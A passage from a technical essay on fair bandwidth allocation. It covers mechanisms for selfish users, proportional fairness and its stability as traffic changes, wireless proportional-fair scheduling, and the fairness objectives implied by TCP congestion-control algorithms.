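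An operator who wants the sum can do better by replacing the logarithm. Caragiannis, Fotakis and Skoulakis (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms*, let each user submit a number θ_i, which the operator uses as a weight in an α-fair objective. The operator then maximises the sum of θ_i x_i^(1−α)/(1−α) and charges everybody the same price per unit. With α = 1 this is Kelly's scheme. For α between 0 and 1, the equilibrium has at least

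(1 + 2√α)/(1 + √α)²

of the largest total, and for some users it has no more. The guarantee is 75% at α = 1, 89% at α = 1/4 and 99% at α = 1/100, so within this range the logarithm is the worst choice for the sum.

The guarantee approaches 100% as α goes to zero, but fails at α = 0, where the highest bidders split the link equally. Suppose each of ten users can use at most a tenth of the link. If two of them tie for the highest bid and the others bid nothing, each of the two gets half the link but can use only a tenth, so total utility is a fifth of the maximum.

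Caragiannis and colleagues also simulated users who learn what to bid. With ten users, one of whom valued the link at least nine times as much as any other, average total utility was 0.92 at α = 0.1 and 0.50 at α = 1. The best possible total was at least 0.9, so the guarantee for α = 1 implies a total of at least 0.675 at equilibrium. The learners must therefore have often been away from equilibrium at α = 1.

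### Withholding capacity to keep users honest

Payments aren't always an option, for example when the users are teams within one company. An operator who wants the log-sum optimum must then ask users what they value, and users may lie. Suppose there are two channels, A and B, each with capacity 1. User 1 can use either channel equally well, and user 2 can use only A. The log-sum optimum, which maximises the product of utilities, gives A to user 2 and B to user 1, so each has utility 1. If user 1 claims that A is twice as good as B, the operator maximises (2x + 1)(1 − x), where x is user 1's share of A. User 1 then gets a quarter of A as well as all of B, for a true utility of 1.25. As user 1 exaggerates more, its true utility approaches 1.5 and user 2's approaches 0.5.

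Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, make honesty the best policy by withholding part of what each user would get. The operator first finds the log-sum optimum from the reports. User i then receives only a fraction of their allocation, equal to

(product of the others' utilities at that optimum) / (product of the others' utilities if user i were absent).

A user loses more of its allocation the more its presence reduces the others' utilities. If halving an allocation halves the utility it gives, user i's final utility is the product of all users' utilities divided by a number that user i can't influence. User i therefore wants the operator to maximise the true product, and an honest report achieves that.

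Every user keeps at least 1/e, or 37%, of their utility at the log-sum optimum. In a move from that optimum to the best allocation without user i, user i loses 100% of their utility, so by the definition of proportional fairness the percentage gains of the other n − 1 users add up to at most 100%. The product of their utilities then rises by a factor of at most (1 + 1/(n − 1))^(n−1), which is 2 for two users and always below e. Cole and colleagues also prove that no method that makes honesty optimal can guarantee every user more than half of their utility at the log-sum optimum.

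This guarantee is strong because it protects each user separately, but enforcing it can reduce utilities more than lying would. In the two-channel example, user 1 keeps all of channel B, and the operator withholds half of channel A from user 2. Their utilities are 1 and 0.5, but both would have done better under lying, with almost 1.5 and slightly more than 0.5. If ten users share one link and utility equals rate, an equal split would need no reports, yet the operator gives each user only 39% of a tenth of the link and leaves 61% of the link idle.

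For users with additive values, Cole and colleagues have a second method that wastes much less when many users compete for every item. Its guarantee depends on the prices that would arise if each user had one unit of artificial money. If every item had a price of 10.5, each user would get at least 10.5/11, or about 95%, of their fair value.

### Budgets that buy nothing else

Another approach is to give every user the same budget of artificial money to spend on links. As in Kelly's scheme, each link divides its capacity in proportion to the spending, but here the money has no other use, so users spend all of it. Economists call this a trading post. On a single link, all users get equal shares.

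With several links or channels, users still have some influence on prices, but even the worst equilibrium has at least half the largest possible geometric mean of utilities, if utilities are concave and every link has at least one user spending on it. The proof resembles the one for clients who choose among servers. Take user i's shares at the log-sum optimum, and let S_i be their cost at equilibrium prices. If user i split their budget over the links in proportion to those costs, they would get at least 1/(S_i + 1) of each optimal share, and so at least that fraction of their optimal utility. At equilibrium they do at least as well. The optimal shares of each link add up to at most the whole link, so the S_i add up to at most the total of all budgets. With budgets of 1, the average of S_i + 1 is therefore at most 2. The geometric mean of S_i + 1 is no larger than the average, so the geometric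 mean of utilities is at least half its optimal value.

An operator could instead ask users for their values and do the spending for them, which amounts to maximising the product of the reported values. *Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents* (2016) shows that lying can then reduce the geometric mean of users' true values by a factor of e^(1/e), about 1.445, when those values are additive.

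In networks like Kelly's, a user's rate is limited by the link where they have bought the least capacity, so money spent on an uncrowded link is largely wasted. An ordinary trading post may then have no equilibrium, for the same reason as in Johari and Tsitsiklis's two-link example. According to *Optimal Nash Equilibria for Bandwidth Allocation* (2019), a modified trading post solves this problem when users need resources in fixed proportions, as they do on a route. For any ε above 0, the operator can configure it so that an equilibrium exists and every equilibrium achieves at least a fraction 1 − ε of the maximum Nash welfare. If utility is proportional to rate, this scheme comes closest of those discussed to leading selfish users to the log-sum optimum of a whole network.

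### One user, many flows

Equal weights and equal budgets both require the operator to know how many users there are. If the network treats flows equally instead, users can raise their share by opening more flows. When one of ten users on a link opens 11 flows and the others open one each, that user gets 55% of the link. The log-sum over flows is still at its maximum, but the geometric mean of the ten users' rates is 36% below what an equal split would give. If users can open flows without penalty, the others have an incentive to do the same. When everybody has 11 flows, the shares are equal again, but each user can still gain by opening a twelfth.

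Bob Briscoe, a network researcher, criticised fairness between flows on these grounds in 2007 and argued that users should be accountable for the congestion they cause. Kelly's payments make them accountable. Splitting a payment over 11 flows doesn't change a user's share of all payments, so the user gains nothing by opening more flows. However, payments favour people with more money.

The other reply is to count users. An Internet provider knows its customers and could give each of them one weight, or one monthly allowance of congestion marks, to divide among their flows. The provider has to do this at the edge of the network, because a router in the middle can distinguish flows but not users. It also has to decide whether a household of five counts as one user or five. The same question arises for the weights in Cole and colleagues' method. They have the operator set the weights because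 users can't be relied on to report them honestly.

Packet dropping avoids the problem because splitting traffic into more flows has no effect. The server responds only to the total rate, and a user's utility depends on their own total.

### Agents trained on a fair objective

If the users are software agents, a designer can change their objectives instead of the rules. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud et al., 2026) trained seven agents in CleanUp, a game where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. Agents that all maximised the log-sum of the group's returns collected about 120 apples per episode, compared with about 40 for agents that maximised the sum, only two of which learned to harvest. The sum optimum has the highest possible total, so the sum-trained agents must have failed to learn their own objective. Under the sum, an agent gets the same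 reward whoever picks an apple, so it is hard for it to learn which of its own actions helped. Agents did best when they gave the others' log-returns a weight of 0.7 relative to their own. For simple two-player games, the paper derives the weight needed to make cooperation an equilibrium. In the game from the first section, with utilities of 9, 4, 3 and 1, this weight is log(9/4)/log 4, or about 0.58. A follow-up, *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma et al., 2026), tried α = 0.5, 1 and 1.5 on CleanUp and on a game about overharvesting. Higher α mostly gave more equal outcomes, but the gains in total apples over sum-trained agents were small, and training became unstable above α = 1. The earlier log-sum method collected as many apples or more, but only the newer method has a proof that learning converges, and the proof assumes that every agent can see the whole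 state of the game.

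## Does log-sum sharing work when traffic changes?

The comparisons so far have assumed a fixed set of users. On a real network, a flow starts when somebody requests a file and ends when the file arrives. Flows that get a low rate stay longer, so the sharing rule affects how many flows there are. Proportional fairness handles this well, while maximising the total rate can do very badly. But every α-fair rule with α above 0 also handles it well, so this is no reason to prefer the logarithm to the other rules.

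### Flows that arrive and leave

In the usual model, flows of each type arrive at random times with files of random size, and all rates adjust at once when a flow arrives or finishes. The load of a type is its number of arrivals per second times its average file size. *Fluid model for a network operating under a fair bandwidth-sharing policy* combines this model with α-fair sharing, a simplified model of how TCP shares bandwidth. A sharing rule is stable if the number of flows in progress doesn't grow without limit.

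Equal sharing of a single link with capacity C and load ρ is stable whenever ρ is below C. The average number of flows is then ρ/(C − ρ), and a flow's throughput, meaning average file size divided by average transfer time, is C − ρ. For example, a 10 Mb/s link with a load of 8 Mb/s has four flows on average, each with a throughput of about 2 Mb/s.

No rule can be stable if some link's load exceeds its capacity. Below capacity, it depends on the rule.

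### The largest total rate can serve less traffic

Two links in a line each have capacity 1. Short flows put a load of 0.5 on each link, and long flows, which cross both, add 0.3, for a total of 0.8 per link. If short flows always go first, a long flow can move only when neither link has a short flow. Each link is free of short flows half of the time, independently of the other, so both are free 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the time. That is less than the 0.3 that long flows need, so their backlog grows. On 1 Gb/s links, it grows by 50 Mb/s and reaches 22.5 gigabytes after an hour.

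Thomas Bonald and Laurent Massoulié drew attention to this kind of failure in 2001. Verloop's *Scheduling in Stochastic Resource-Sharing Systems* (2009) proves the general condition. If short flows have priority and put a load of ρ_i on link i, the long flows are stable when their load is below the product (1 − ρ_1)(1 − ρ_2)… over all the links, and unstable when it is above. With ten links and a short-flow load of 0.5 on each, long flows pile up once their load exceeds about a thousandth of a link's capacity.

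Whenever only one of the two links has short flows, the other link is idle even though long flows are waiting to use it.

Giving short flows priority is one way to maximise the total rate at every moment. When both links have short flows, serving them gives a total of 2, compared with 1 for a long flow. When only one link has short flows, the total is 1 either way, so the example needs short flows to win ties. If long flows win ties, short flows move only when both links have them. The two links then serve their short flows at the same times, which takes up half the time and leaves up to 0.5 for the long flows, more than they need.

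With three links, the problem remains under every tie-breaking rule. Serving short flows on two links takes priority over serving a long flow, so the third link is sometimes idle while long flows wait. That link's short flows need half its time, so the long flows get less than the other half. If the long flows' load is just under 0.5, they pile up even though no link is overloaded.

In the two-link example, priority for short flows carries 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.25 units of traffic on average, while a stable rule carries all 1.3 that users offer. Bonald and Proutière (2003) argue in *Insensitive bandwidth sharing in data networks* that maximising the average rate per flow at each moment can lead to the lowest possible average in the long run, because that average falls to zero as the number of flows grows.

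### Why proportional fairness keeps queues finite

Massoulié (2007), in *Structural properties of proportional fairness*, uses the log-sum itself to study stability. Let n_r be the number of flows of type r, ρ_r their load and X_r the total rate they get between them. Proportional fairness chooses the feasible X_r that maximise the sum of n_r log X_r. Consider the quantity

L = (sum of n_r log X_r) − (sum of n_r log ρ_r).

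L is how much larger the log-sum of the flows' rates is than it would be if each type got exactly enough to keep up with its arrivals. If every link has spare capacity, the network could give each type slightly more than its load, so L is above zero whenever any flow is in progress.

The following version of the argument replaces random arrivals with their averages. With an average file size of s_r, the number of type-r flows changes at the rate (ρ_r − X_r)/s_r. The rates X_r change too, but since they already maximise the log-sum, a small change in them has no first-order effect on L. Hence

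rate of change of L = sum over types of (1/s_r) × (ρ_r − X_r) × (log X_r − log ρ_r).

If a type gets more than its load, the first bracket is negative and the second is positive, and the signs swap if it gets less, so every term is zero or negative. The terms can't all be zero, because proportional fairness always fills some link while the loads fill none. So L keeps falling until no flows are left.

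For example, suppose the two-link network has 30 long flows and 10 short flows on each link, all with average file size 1. The long flows get 30/50 = 0.6 of each link and the short flows get 0.4. Long flows then leave faster than they arrive, while short flows accumulate. L is 30 log(0.6/0.3) + 20 log(0.4/0.5), or 16.3, and it falls by about 0.25 per unit of time.

Massoulié's theorem covers random arrivals, flows that change type along the way, and phase-type file sizes, a family of distributions that can approximate any other. Bonald and Massoulié had already proved stability for exponentially distributed sizes under every α-fair rule with α above 0, weighted or not. *Network stability under max-min fair bandwidth sharing* (2010) deals with much more general file-size distributions under max-min fairness. Unlike a job in an ordinary queueing network, a file needs capacity on every link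 of its route at once, which complicates the analysis.

A stable allocation can still be unfair. Verloop shows that giving long flows absolute priority over short ones is stable whenever no link is overloaded, because under this policy a link is never idle while it has work.

The theorems for the α-fair family also need a convex set of feasible rates. Verloop reports that when the set is not convex, or changes over time, stability can depend on α, and in some cases raising α reduces the amount of traffic the network can handle.

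### How long transfers take

Stability says only that transfers finish eventually. For the two-link network under proportional fairness, there are exact formulas for the average number of flows. With ρ_0 for the load of the long flows, they are

short flows on link i: ρ_i/(1 − ρ_0 − ρ_i)

long flows: [ρ_0/(1 − ρ_0)] × (1 + average number of short flows on both links).

With the loads from the example, there are on average 2.5 short flows on each link and 2.57 long flows in the network. A short flow's throughput is 0.5/2.5 = 0.2, and a long flow's is 0.3/2.57 = 0.117. If short flows had priority, their throughput would be 0.5. Keeping the long flows from piling up therefore makes short transfers take 2.5 times as long as they would with priority.

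These averages depend on file sizes only through the loads. Queueing theorists call a sharing rule with this property insensitive. Bonald and Proutière illustrate the value of insensitivity with Erlang's 1917 formula for the share of telephone calls that a network has to turn away. The formula doesn't depend on how call lengths vary, so engineers could keep using it as calling habits changed. File sizes vary far more than an exponential distribution allows, but an insensitive rule would still let engineers plan a network from load forecasts alone.

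A rule is insensitive if and only if it satisfies a balance condition, which requires that removing one flow of type A changes type B's total rate by the same factor as removing one flow of type B changes type A's. On the two-link line with N flows in all, proportional fairness gives the n_0 long flows a share n_0/N of each link and the short flows the rest. Removing a short flow multiplies the long flows' total rate by N/(N − 1), and removing a long flow multiplies the short flows' total rate by the same factor.

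Bonald and Proutière prove that, among rules that maximise a sum of utilities of rates, only proportional fairness can be insensitive, and only in networks they call homogeneous hypercubes. These include single links and lines of equal links, but most networks are not of this kind. This gives the logarithm a narrow advantage over other values of α.

Massoulié tried to extend this advantage to all networks by changing the rule slightly. Let P(n) be the largest possible product of the types' total rates, where each type's rate appears once for each of its flows. The modified rule gives type r a total rate of P(n) divided by P with one type-r flow fewer. It is insensitive on any network with a convex set of feasible rates, and stable whenever no link is overloaded. It wastes capacity when there are few flows. If two types share one link and have one flow each, P is 1/4 with both flows and 1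 with either alone, so each type gets a quarter of the link and half of it is unused. With ten flows each, each type gets 0.487 of the link, close to the 0.5 it would get under proportional fairness.

Massoulié conjectured that very long queues are about equally unlikely under proportional fairness and its modified version, but only the modified rule is insensitive in general. *Insensitivity of Proportional Fairness in Critically Loaded Bandwidth Sharing Networks* (2014) shows that proportional fairness is also insensitive in the limit where links run close to capacity.

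In practice the choice between fair rules may matter less than the theory suggests. Bonald, Massoulié and colleagues (2006) simulated several small networks with changing traffic in *A Queueing Analysis of Max-Min Fairness, Proportional Fairness and Balanced Fairness*. Where three routes branched off a shared link, flows had practically the same throughput under max-min and proportional fairness. Where results differed on wired networks, the differences were small. With fixed users, however, the two rules gave clearly different totals on the line network.

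### Radio networks and equal airtime

The choice matters most in wireless networks, because some users can receive data much faster than others. Suppose a base station sends to two phones, one at a time. The nearer phone can receive 10 Mb/s and the farther one 1 Mb/s. If the nearer phone gets a fraction t of the time, the rates are 10t and 1 − t, and their product is largest at t = 1/2, whatever the phones' top speeds are.

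| Rule | Time for the fast phone | Rates (Mb/s) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 100% | 10, 0 | 10 |
| Proportional fairness | 50% | 5, 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Max-min fairness | 9% | 0.91, 0.91 | 1.82 |

Proportional fairness gives the two phones equal airtime here, so the slow phone can't slow the fast one down by taking more than an equal share. The price of fairness, the fraction of the maximum total rate that is lost, is 45% for proportional fairness and 82% for max-min fairness.

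Mobile base stations commonly reach this allocation without knowing the optimum, by using a proportional-fair scheduler. In each time slot, the scheduler serves the phone with the highest ratio of current possible rate to recent average rate. This choice raises the log-sum most because the log-sum adds up percentage gains. With constant signals, the ratios become equal when each phone has half the time (10/5 = 1/0.5 = 2).

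Signals usually vary, and the scheduler uses this variation to increase throughput. Suppose the fast phone's possible rate is 15 or 5 Mb/s with equal probability in each slot, and the slow phone's is 1.5 or 0.5 Mb/s, independently. The scheduler serves whichever phone has the higher rate relative to its own average, and splits the slots evenly when both rates are high or both are low. The phones average 6.25 and 0.625 Mb/s, 25% more than if they took turns regardless of signal.

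The contrast between the rules is just as strong in networks where devices relay each other's data. Radunović and Le Boudec proved in *Rate Performance Objectives of Multihop Wireless Networks* that, if battery life is not a constraint, max-min fairness gives every flow the rate of the worst flow. In a wired network, a fast flow may use links that a slow one doesn't need, so slowing it down wouldn't help the slow flow. In their radio model, a faster flow can always give up some airtime or power to help a slower one, so max-min fairness keeps shifting these until the rates are equal. Maximising the total rate had the opposite fault, because with enough power and steady signals only the most efficient flow got any rate.

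Radunović and Le Boudec cited measurements of the same effect in early Wi-Fi. Several devices near a base station could send at 11 Mb/s and one distant device at 1 Mb/s, yet all of them got about 1 Mb/s. They recommended redesigning Wi-Fi around proportional fairness. In their simulations of many random networks, α near 1 gave a good compromise between total rate and equality across different layouts and power limits. The simulations assumed an ideal protocol with full knowledge of the network, so they compare objectives, not working systems.

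The results so far assume a fixed set of devices. When users come and go, the result depends on which users create the load. The next table uses standard queueing formulas for the 10 and 1 Mb/s phones, assuming exponentially distributed file sizes with the same average for both groups. The rule that maximises the total rate always serves fast phones first.

| Traffic from fast and slow phones (Mb/s) | Rule | Throughput, fast phones | Throughput, slow phones |
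|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | Largest total | 9.5 | 0.448 |
| | Proportional fairness | 4.5 | 0.450 |
| | Max-min fairness | 1.1 | 0.464 |
| 8 and 0.1 | Largest total | 2.0 | 0.07 |
| | Proportional fairness | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| | Max-min fairness | 0.55 | 0.29 |

In the first case, slow phones take up ten times as much airtime as fast ones, so they mostly compete with each other. Max-min fairness raises their throughput by 3% over proportional fairness but cuts the fast phones' throughput by three quarters. Bonald and colleagues found the same pattern with rates of 3 and 1 Mb/s, and concluded that the apparent trade-off between efficiency and fairness disappears once traffic changes. That conclusion is too general, because the trade-off returns in the second case, where fast phones create most of the load. There, max-min fairness nearly triples the slow phones' throughput at the expense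 of the fast ones.

The first case also counts against log-sum sharing, because serving fast phones first doubles their throughput compared with proportional fairness and reduces the slow phones' throughput by less than 1%. This rule is stable in a single cell because the base station is never idle while a phone is waiting, unlike on the line network, where the rule can be unstable.

### What Internet senders maximise

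On the wired Internet, each sender's congestion control sets its own rate, with no central scheduler dividing the capacity. How the senders respond to delay or packet loss determines which objective, if any, they jointly maximise. As in Kelly's payment scheme, a sender with utility U settles at the rate x where U′(x) equals the price, which here is the congestion signal. We can therefore find U′ from how the sender's rate depends on that signal.

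Vegas, a version of TCP from the 1990s, tries to keep a fixed number of its own packets, w, waiting in queues. By Little's law that number is the sender's rate times the queueing delay on its route, so

rate = w / (sum of queueing delays on the route).

This is Kelly's formula for proportionally fair rates with queueing delay as the shadow price, so the utility U is w log x. FAST, a later design for high-speed, long-distance links, has the same equilibrium.

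Reno, the classic version of TCP, has a rate x inversely proportional to the round-trip time and the square root of the loss fraction, as in Kelly's model. The loss fraction acts as the price, and solving for it gives a value proportional to 1/x². This is the slope of α-fair utility with α = 2 and a weight of one over the square of the round-trip time. CUBIC, the default in Linux, Windows and Apple's systems, has a rate inversely proportional to the loss fraction to the power 3/4. This gives α = 4/3 and a much weaker dependence on the round-trip time, although CUBIC behaves like Reno on slow or short routes.

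On the line of two links with one flow of each type, the long flow would get the following shares of a link.

| Congestion control | Implied α | Equal round-trip times | Long flow's round trip twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegas, FAST | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| CUBIC | 4/3 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Reno | 2 | 0.41 | 0.26 |

So in this example CUBIC gives the proportionally fair rates when the long route takes twice as long, even though its objective has no logarithm. Idealised versions of all four are also weighted α-fair rules, so the stability theorem for changing traffic covers them.

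The calculation assumes that everybody uses the same method. Vegas slows down as soon as a queue builds, while Reno and CUBIC keep speeding up until the queue overflows and drops packets. A Vegas user who shares a link with them therefore tends to get much less than an equal share, and a selfish user has reason to switch. This makes it very hard to get proportional fairness from the senders alone.

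BBR, which Google introduced in 2016, fits none of these objectives. A BBR sender estimates its maximum delivery rate and minimum round-trip time from recent measurements, and sends at about the estimated rate. The first version largely ignored packet loss. A BBR sender's rate depends on its own past measurements, not on a price that all senders on the link face, so we can't derive a U′ from it.

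Routers can also make the senders' methods matter less. A router that keeps a separate queue for each flow and serves the queues in turn gives equal rates on its own link to all flows that have enough to send, whether they use Vegas or BBR. A person with more flows can still get a larger share of the link.
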